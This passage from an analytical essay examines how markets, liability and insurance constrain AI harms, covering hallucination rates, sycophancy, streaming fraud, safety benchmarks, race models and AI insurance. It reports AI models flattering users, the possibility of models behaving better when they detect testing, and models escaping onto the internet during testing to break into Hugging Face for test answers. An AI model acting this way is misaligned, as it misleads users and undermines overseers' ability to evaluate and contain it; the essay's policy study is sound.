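Bad publicity can reverse the result. If newspapers report the flaw and 0.5% of subscribers leave, most of them unharmed, the company loses 50,000 customers and $12 million a year, so the $5 million fix pays for itself. Market discipline therefore depends a good deal on people who heard about the harm but did not suffer it themselves.

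The assumption that only a tenth of victims leave is also questionable. Some people will not realise that the chatbot was at fault, and others will not want to abandon years of saved conversations. Businesses often find it easier to switch. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) mentions that GitHub, which hosts software projects, now sells a programming assistant that passes work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Customers of such a product can change models without changing anything else.

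### Whether buyers reward models that guess less

AI models sometimes state invented facts, known as hallucinations. The person who asked the question usually bears the harm, so market discipline ought to have a good chance of reducing hallucinations. Buyers can also look up how often each model invents facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, asks them 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software.

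Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions the model declined. If a model fails to answer 40 questions correctly, giving wrong answers to 20 and declining the other 20, its rate is 50%.

Guessing rates varied widely in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed even more often, at 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

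A low rate doesn't make a model the best choice for everyone, because a model can achieve it by declining many questions. The table shows approximate results for 100 of the test's questions, calculated here from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
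| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the answer to a question, it guesses more than half the time. It still gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 because it has the answers to so many questions. Gemini 4 Argon gives hardly any wrong answers, but it leaves half the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

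A sensible buyer's choice of model depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose a law firm spends $10 looking up each answer the model doesn't give. If each wrong answer costs the firm $100, then 100 questions cost it $700 with Gemini 4 Argon and $1,290 with Claude Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer costs only $20, the totals are $540 and $330. Gemini 4 Argon, the more cautious model, is the better buy when a wrong answer costs more than about four times as much as a missing one.

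The main reason to doubt that the market will reward caution is that buyers who never notice wrong answers won't count them against a model and will choose the one that answers the most questions. A lawyer who cites a precedent the model invented will learn of the error when the judge discovers it, but someone who asks for a historical date may repeat the wrong one for years.

Sellers and reviewers treat a low hallucination rate as a selling point. Martindale (2026) calls Google's model the least likely to hallucinate in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits Google's return to the top three laboratories partly to lower hallucinations. OpenAI's rate had also fallen in September, from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

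Showing that buyers respond is harder. Google at first gave Argon and Carbon only to selected users, so most customers couldn't have switched to them. The French trade site LeMagIT judged in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's 83% price rise and worries about cybersecurity mattered more than its fall in hallucinations. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses more than its predecessor, costs 20% less and ranks higher overall.

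The ranking gives sellers a modest reason to reduce hallucinations. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the hallucination rate counts for 5% of the headline score and accuracy for 10%. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 59% to 11% would add about 2.4 points to its score. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were only one point apart in November, so a gain of that size could change the order at the top.

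Competition has probably helped to reduce invented facts, though nobody has published sales figures that would show how much customers care about them. Carbon's rate of invented facts is 4% at its medium setting, instead of 11%, and Google has the data to test whether law firms and hospitals choose that setting more often than other customers do.

### Customers who like being flattered

Flattery is harder for markets to correct because customers often enjoy it. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his sister may be pleased to hear that he was, and he is unlikely to cancel his subscription because of that answer.

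OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted screenshots of the model praising plainly bad ideas, and many people mocked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, faster than most regulators could have acted.

OpenAI's explanation of why it released the update is less encouraging. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signals limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. Customer approval therefore helped to cause the problem, although public ridicule later led OpenAI to fix it.

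In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users protested, and within about a day OpenAI's Sam Altman promised paying customers they could have the old model back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. Some of the protesters missed GPT-4o's writing style or had built their work around it, and others had grown attached to it, so the protest was about more than flattery. But it showed OpenAI that a company can lose more goodwill by removing a pleasant model than by keeping it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

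Experiments confirm that people tend to prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people consider personal conflicts with the help of either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

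Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in conversations about politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants enjoyed sycophantic chatbots more than ones that disagreed with them. They also thought the sycophantic ones were unbiased, which suggests many users don't recognise flattery.

People may like flattery less when they can check the answer. María Victoria Carro (2024) gave participants factual questions and a chatbot that agreed with whatever they suggested, and they trusted it less than a control group trusted an ordinary chatbot. An accountant whose model approves every mistake in the books will find out at the end of the year, but a man who asks a model whether he was right to shout at his sister has no correct answer to check its reply against.

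Market discipline may therefore reduce flattery in business products and increase it in personal ones. The latest complaints about OpenAI could have either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, largely because it is bad at working out what users want. Altman has promised to make the next models "nice to work with". If that means the models understand requests better, customer pressure will have made them more reliable, but OpenAI could also satisfy many customers by making the models more agreeable.

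### Fake music and fake listeners

Fraud with AI-made music is unusual because neither the listener nor the streaming service loses much from it. Streaming services typically pool a share of their income and divide it among rights holders according to how many plays their tracks get. A fraudster can generate thousands of tracks and have bots play them. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million this way.

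Suppose the pool is $1 million and AI-made tracks account for 2% of plays. If bots generate 85% of those plays, the fraudsters collect $17,000. The service pays out $1 million either way, so the money comes from other musicians.

The French streaming service Deezer has done more than most of its rivals to limit AI-made tracks. It receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, but they attract only 1–3% of listening, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. Deezer estimated that up to 85% of plays of AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has kept more than 42 million of these tracks out of its recommendations since it began detecting them. By the end of 2026, users will also be able to exclude AI-made music from their searches.

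Deezer says its customers want this, and there is evidence that they do. 송 reports that 45% of users would like to filter out AI-made music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 80% wanted such music to be labelled.

The same survey shows why listeners couldn't have brought this about by themselves. In it, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-made music in their playlists, but Deezer's data suggest that 57% of people do. The figures come from different sources and may not describe the same people. Still, many listeners evidently can't recognise AI-made music, so they can't punish a service that doesn't disclose it.

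Deezer shows listeners which tracks are AI-made. It has a commercial reason to do so, because it is much smaller than Spotify and needs something to set it apart. Since June 2026, it has even helped users of rival services find AI-made tracks in their playlists on those services (Dent, 2026, *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*). A competitor can thus give customers information they lack. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year.

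The filter will do less to stop the fraud itself, because bots can play a track whether or not it is labelled. Musicians get their money back only if the service recognises the fake plays and leaves them out when it divides the royalty pool. Services have some reason to do that, since they can't operate without music from record labels and artists, but their listeners are unlikely to check whether they do.

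### Paying writers for their work

Writers whose work trains a model are usually in a weaker position than musicians on a streaming service, because the AI company may have no contract with them. They aren't its customers either, so they can't threaten to cancel. But if they have something the company still needs, they can refuse to supply it without payment.

Some large publishers have persuaded AI companies to pay for their work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that its owner, News Corp, would receive more than $250 million over five years for letting OpenAI use its articles. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20–25 million a year. These publishers have leverage because AI companies want fresh, reliable news and publishers can withhold future reporting. Novelists lack that leverage over books that AI companies have already copied.

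Smaller sites need a cheaper way to sell access to their pages, because AI companies won't negotiate with each one. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing Pay per Crawl, which lets a website's owner set a price for crawling. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the code for "payment required", and the crawler must agree to the price to get the page. Unlike a robots.txt file, this system can enforce the owner's wishes.

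Most people would probably earn little by charging AI crawlers for access to their pages. At a hypothetical half a cent per page, a news site with 20,000 page requests a day from AI crawlers would earn $36,500 a year, while a blogger with 20 a day would earn $36.50. The companies that run the crawlers may also decide that neither site is worth the price.

Copyright law and the power of search engines also limit this market. A company that expects a court to rule that training on published text is legal has less reason to buy a licence, so the price of licences depends partly on the law. In 2025 publishers could tell Google not to train its Gemini models on their articles, but they couldn't keep those articles out of Google's AI summaries without also limiting how those articles appeared in ordinary search results. Few publishers can accept that, because they depend on search for readers.

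Payment from AI companies works fairly well for publishers that have valuable new writing and can withhold it. It does little for individual writers, and almost nothing for work the companies have already collected.

### Published safety comparisons

If buyers can't judge how safe a model is, someone else can test it for them. Artificial Analysis tests whether models invent facts, and now also scores them on whether they are truthful, admit uncertainty and avoid flattery. In some of its other tests, models lose credit for useful work if they are careless. When agents do legal tasks, for example, work that contains a serious invented fact gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. In another test, agents use simulated business software and get credit only for what they complete without breaking the rules.

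A law firm could learn more from the legal test than from a general ranking, because a highly ranked model isn't necessarily cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall in November, but it guesses on more than half of the factual questions it can't answer correctly.

Buyers need outside testers partly because companies evaluate their own models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published results after the launch. A company can have innocent reasons for doing this, such as correcting an error, but a customer who chose the model on launch day was comparing numbers that later changed.

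Companies can also train a model to do well on a test they have seen, which improves the score without improving the product. Testers guard against this by keeping questions secret. For its factual test, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so developers don't seem to have tuned their models to the public questions. But secret questions don't help if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Tests that rely on an AI grader may also reward answers that users don't want. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that such a grader scores highly.

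The best-known evidence on whether published scores make sellers more careful comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores improved and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found no good evidence of the health benefit. A salmonella outbreak had raised cases in southern California before the grades were introduced, and the later fall was mostly due to the end of that outbreak.

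AI safety scores can improve while harm stays the same. A safety comparison is most likely to help when the test closely resembles what customers do and the customer would suffer the harm. A company has little reason to pay more for an agent that scores well on protecting strangers. Even with perfect information, buyers of a screening tool or a pricing agent may choose the product that shifts harm onto someone else.

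### How a race can punish the careful firm

Being careful usually takes time, and the time may be worth more to a firm than the customers it would lose by hurrying. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a race between two firms. In each round, both firms choose whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. The first firm to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they finish together. A firm that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

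Suppose the prize is $200 million and a careful firm needs two years to reach it. A firm that hurries works one and a half times as fast, but with a 50% chance of disaster. The first two columns of numbers in the table use Han and colleagues' formula, without the smaller sums that firms earn and spend along the way. The last two columns add a reputation effect that isn't in their model, which moves $30 million a year of business from a firm that hurries to a careful rival. All figures are averages in millions of dollars a year.

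| | First firm | Second firm | First firm, with reputation | Second firm, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the second hurries | 0 | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Both hurry | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Without the reputation effect, each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Hurrying earns it 75 instead of 50 if its rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of nothing if its rival hurries. So both hurry and earn 37.5 each, although each would earn 50 if both were careful. At this speed, according to Han and colleagues' formula, this conflict arises whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, the danger is great enough to make firms careful without outside pressure.

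When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the two firms in the model do better overall by hurrying, but this counts only their own gains and losses. Others who would be harmed by the disaster might well prefer the firms to slow down at a much lower risk.

With reputation taken into account, a firm does better by being careful if its rival is careful, earning 50 rather than the 45 it would get by hurrying. If the rival hurries, hurrying still earns more, 37.5 against 30. The better choice therefore depends on how far the firm trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues compare the average result of each choice, and by that rule the firm should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will be.

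The result depends on where the lost customers go. If they stop buying the product instead of moving to the careful firm, that firm gets nothing when its rival hurries, and the required confidence rises from 60% to 88%. But if more than $37.5 million a year of business moves to the careful firm, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. When both firms hurry, reputation has no effect, because customers have no careful firm to go to.

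Askell and colleagues list five things that make firms more likely to be careful together. One is trust that the others will be careful. The other four concern the pay-offs, and reputation can improve two of them by reducing both what a firm gains by hurrying while its rival is careful and what the careful firm loses. They also expect cooperation to be easier when firms meet repeatedly, because a firm that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But in Han and colleagues' race, the outcome was no safer when firms copied what their rival had done in the previous round, probably because the winner has taken the prize before retaliation can hurt it.

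Careful firms can also put pressure on a careless one more directly. In Han and colleagues' model, they can slow it down, for example by reporting its misconduct to the press or refusing to work with it, though this also sets them back somewhat. Strong enough sanctions get firms out of the trap. But where hurrying would have done no harm, sanctions just slow progress. Firms can avoid that drawback by rewarding careful rivals instead, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them.

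The model's weakest assumption is that the race ends with a large prize. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no finishing line, and that firms in second place often do well by learning from the leader's mistakes. A lead now lasts a few months, so the prize for any one release is much smaller than in the model. But close competition also means that a firm that pauses for six weeks can lose its place. Drug companies race too, yet they seldom skip safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers together have made skipping them too expensive.

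A dispute in early 2026 gave some idea of how much business can move to a firm that customers regard as more responsible. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Within days Anthropic's Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the research firm Sensor Tower recorded a sharp jump in people deleting ChatGPT. Anthropic gained consumers but lost a very large customer. OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered for long, since the number of weekly ChatGPT users still grew by almost half in the year to September.

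## Liability and insurance as a price on harm

Someone who is harmed by a careless firm but isn't its customer can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, therefore gives a firm a reason to protect strangers as well as customers. Insurers matter because they usually end up paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers pay 90% of the money victims receive through such claims.

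### How a court turns harm into a cost

The chatbot company with 10 million subscribers had no reason to spend $5 million a year on a fix, because the flaw cost it only $2.4 million in cancellations. The flaw cost its victims $10 million. If courts made the company compensate all of them, leaving the flaw in would cost it $12.4 million, and it would pay for the fix. In theory, a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents.

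Real courts fall well short of this. Each victim lost only $100, and few people sue over so little. If one victim in ten claims, the company pays $1 million in compensation and the flaw costs it $3.4 million in total, so it still has no reason to fix the flaw. Class actions, in which many people sue together, make small claims more worthwhile.

Victims also have to show that the company caused the harm, and often that it was negligent, meaning that it didn't take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove negligence. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that people harmed by AI in Britain mostly have to prove negligence, although the AI industry has no settled standard for what counts as reasonable care.

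Some claims still lead to payment. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing a company that sells screening software.

Contracts then determine which firm bears the cost. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. If a clinic pays $5,000 a year for a model and the model's mistake costs the clinic $2 million, the clinic can recover at most $5,000. Developers protect their customers against copyright claims, but CSIS reports that this protection doesn't cover injuries, discrimination or cyberattacks. The limit on liability doesn't bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract, but the patient may find it easier to sue the clinic.

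Liability is only partly an alternative to law, since legislatures and courts set the price and can lower it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials on President Trump's AI task force made this recommendation at a meeting in November. Easing liability might reveal more problems, but it could also weaken the incentive to prevent them.

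### The insurer as inspector

Insurance can make a firm less careful, because a firm that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard.

In the earlier clinic example, the agent gets one medicine order in a hundred wrong, and the nurse would catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a year, each mistake that reaches a patient costs the clinic an average of $1,000 in compensation, and the nurse costs $40,000 a year. The table shows the clinic's total yearly cost, leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit.

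| | Without the nurse | With the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance at a fixed $100,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Insurance priced by the actual risk | $100,000 | $50,000 |

An uninsured clinic keeps the nurse, but a clinic with a fixed premium saves $40,000 by letting her go, and 90 more mistakes then reach patients each year. The third insurer restores the incentive to keep her by charging $100,000 without the nurse and $10,000 with her. To set those premiums, it has to inspect the clinic and confirm that the nurse works there and reads the orders.

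Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. If the clinic has to pay the first $500 of every claim, the nurse saves it $45,000, which is just enough to justify keeping her even if the premium is fixed. An insurer can also make the review a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the clinic has dropped it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, gives two reasons for insurers to do this. Lower risk lets them charge less and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money.

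Some insurers have gone further and paid for safety research. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. In 1959, car insurers set up an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Governments helped in both cases. The fire codes gain legal force only when a state or city adopts them, and nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance.

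### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. A precaution that halved that chance would be worth $500 million to society but at most $25 million to the company.

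Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, because the company must pay for part of the expected harm in advance. But insurers have limited money too, and Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The table adds that much cover to the example and compares the result with a much smaller firm facing a smaller disaster.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the firm | $50 billion | $1 billion |
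| Harm, with a 1 in 1,000 chance | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Firm's expected loss without insurance | $50 million | $1 million |
| Firm's expected cost with $20 billion of cover | $70 million | $20 million |

Insurance makes a small firm face the full expected harm but changes little for a large one. Private insurers could not do much more, because the whole American property and casualty industry has about $1.1 trillion in spare capital.

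Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that the small firm's case is realistic. Judson Boomhower studied Texas producers after the state began requiring insurance, which made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers did considerably less environmental damage, and some production moved to larger firms with better records.

### When insurance might reduce harm

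People have argued for years over whether insurers make firms safer or merely pay for their accidents, mostly by trading examples. Trout tries to replace the examples with a general method:

1. Start with how careful firms are under liability and market pressure, without insurance.
2. Look for distortions that leave them less careful than they should be. These set the limit on what insurance could improve.
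3. Count the moral hazard that insurance would add.
4. Ask how much insurers would do to prevent losses, which depends on the type of customer, the type of risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete.

Insurance reduces harm if the effort in the last step outweighs the moral hazard. Being judgment-proof is the best-known distortion, but Trout adds others, including overconfidence, managers who will have left before a rare disaster happens, and the hope of a government rescue.

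The method also separates accidents by who suffers and how badly. The examples for AI are Trout's.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| Rare and catastrophic | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

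Insurers can add least where customers suffer small, frequent harms, because firms that cause them already lose business. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that hit outsiders. When the article appeared in December 2025, the escaping model was hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing with their safeguards off had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Customer data was not affected, so this was far from a catastrophe. But Hugging Face was an outsider with no contract with OpenAI, and according to CSIS, OpenAI had not agreed to Hugging Face's request for $100 million worth of computing for community defences.

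Even when AI companies are liable for harm, they have too little incentive to fund safety research that also benefits their rivals. An insurer could correct this. Suppose a project costs $60 million and would cut expected losses by $20 million at each of five AI companies. No company will pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for a rival to publish the results. An insurer that covers all five would save $100 million and has no stake in which of them wins the race. Five insurers that each cover one company would have the same problem as the companies. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own.

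The model for this is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout concedes that the plants already had liability insurance before the accident, from an ordinary insurer that made some effort to monitor them. The inspections also rely on a federal regulator that can take away an operator's licence, so the example supports insurance alongside regulation better than insurance in place of it.

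### Why Trout wants a mandate

AI companies are unlikely to buy catastrophe insurance voluntarily. A judgment-proof firm, which lacks the assets to pay the damages it would owe, has little reason to insure against them, and overconfident founders don't think they need insurance. Ordinary policies wouldn't help much, because they exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for any single mistake. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes. Companies couldn't meet it with a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its owner, because then nobody outside the company would inspect it.

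Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and states that the company did not fund the research. A mandate could bring such companies a great deal of business. But Trout sees little case for intervening in the market for smaller AI risks, where AIUC operates now.

Trout also doubts that the biggest developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense. Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion bill, but several start-ups probably could not. Trout had earlier called the inability to pay damages the industry's main distortion, but now puts more weight on the race for customers. Trout asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The answer depends on the size of the disaster, as the trillion-dollar example shows.

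The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is the weaker part of the argument. Trout relies on press reports of rushed safety tests and on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers could want this even if companies already spent enough on safety. The article also does not estimate how much a mandate would help.

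### How insurers responded to AI in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business policies neither included nor excluded AI, so they generally covered AI losses by default. This "silent AI" cover can be expensive for insurers, because they never charged for it and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. A July 2026 report from AIUC and others estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. Businesses can't fully rely on this cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

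In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, while the other two remove only part of this coverage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach, since they apply to any harm "arising out of" a very broadly defined technology.

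More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to press reporting that CSIS cites. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. But a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed thinks adoption will follow the filings, and Verisk is already drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

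CSIS also reproduces an analysis of how eight types of business insurance policy treat 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. For instance, businesses could still insure against injuries caused by faulty AI under product and general liability policies.

Insurers have understandable reasons to retreat. They can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully, and the customers with the most dangerous uses are the most eager to buy cover (adverse selection). Past losses are little help with pricing because they range from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Insurers most fear correlated errors, which could bring 10,000 claims at the same time.

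A small specialist market has begun to fill the gap:

- Munich Re has sold performance cover since 2018. It agrees an error rate with the customer and pays out if the model does worse.
- Armilla covers invented facts and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC offers up to $50 million, on condition that the customer's agents meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers check them every quarter.
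- CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

AIUC's arrangement is the closest to the inspector in the clinic example. Coverage limits are small, though, and some products exclude the businesses that most need them. One AXA XL product covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The leading developers can't get enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case.

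### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking. They found that their existing policies covered hacking losses without mentioning them, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the result as a success to repeat with AI. Applicants for cyber insurance now fill in a long questionnaire about their security, and those with better safeguards pay lower premiums.

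Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 study, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, is much bleaker. As CSIS summarises it, cyber insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, and did little to make their customers more secure. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

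Both accounts can be partly right. A questionnaire may prompt a company to install a safeguard it had neglected. But the company answers for itself, and an insurer that never checks the answers can't tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful. In the clinic example, such an insurer would charge the low premium to anyone who claims to employ a nurse. Insurers that do check may lose business to those that don't.

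Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price it from a series of large breaches. AI insurers have less time, and if they waited for a similar series of AI disasters, the harm that insurance is meant to help prevent would already have happened. They could do better than cyber insurers if they get reliable information early, and AIUC's quarterly tests are a start.

### Four proposals to bring insurers back

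CSIS reads the failure of cyber insurance as an argument for building the missing checks into AI insurance from the start. It makes four proposals:

- The government should run a database of AI incidents, with protection for companies that report voluntarily and compulsory reporting of the most severe cases.
- State and federal officials should review the wording of exclusions. Insurers should also have to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as the Lloyd's insurance market in London required for hacking from 2019.
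- Congress should prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses.
- Governments should license independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards.

The incident database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff are far more sceptical about insurers, but they also want incident data to be collected compulsorily. Regulators and customers could learn from the database too, so it would be useful even if insurance never made anyone safer.

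In one sketch of the backstop, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe, a pool funded by the AI industry would cover the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. If the pool held $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave the government to pay $79.5 billion. Unless the industry paid for that protection, it would have less reason to prevent the disasters that worry people most. CSIS wants industry money to be used first for this reason, but that would only reduce the moral hazard.

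The fourth proposal is the most disputed. Connecticut plans to license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules address one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still depend on developers for business, and strict ones might lose it. Assigning verifiers at random would better address Weil's objection. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification idea, paid for CSIS's report.

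### Whether an exclusion is a warning or a failure

If experienced insurers won't cover a technology at any price, perhaps businesses should be more careful with it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that insurers' withdrawal could lead to stronger safety standards, because both companies and insurers would need them. Excluding AI from coverage also removes moral hazard, since a large hospital that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes itself has a strong reason to keep a nurse involved.

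An exclusion works less well for a small clinic. If the clinic can't pay a $2 million claim, it may go bankrupt and the injured patient may get very little. Because it would bear only part of the loss, the clinic also has less reason than the hospital to be careful. Insurance could have paid the patient, and an insurer might have insisted on the nurse.

An exclusion's usefulness as a warning also depends on its wording. W.R. Berkley filed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It applies equally to a clinic that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot and one whose AI agent orders medicine, so neither learns anything about its own risk. Premiums of $10,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second would be much more informative. A blanket exclusion is mostly a sign that insurers can't tell the two apart, which makes it a market failure with some value as a warning.

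The failure may be temporary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop as it did for hacking. The existence of specialist products supports their argument, but the low limits on those products don't yet. It would be a good sign if insurers that exclude AI at the next renewals offered to sell the cover back to customers who meet safety conditions.

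CSIS worries mainly that businesses without cover will adopt AI more slowly. A simulation by Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, illustrates how that could happen. A language model made the decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 simulated days, in three pairs of runs, with and without insurance. By the end, 84% of firms used AI when they could buy insurance and 75% when they couldn't. An average of 1.3 firms per run went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it.

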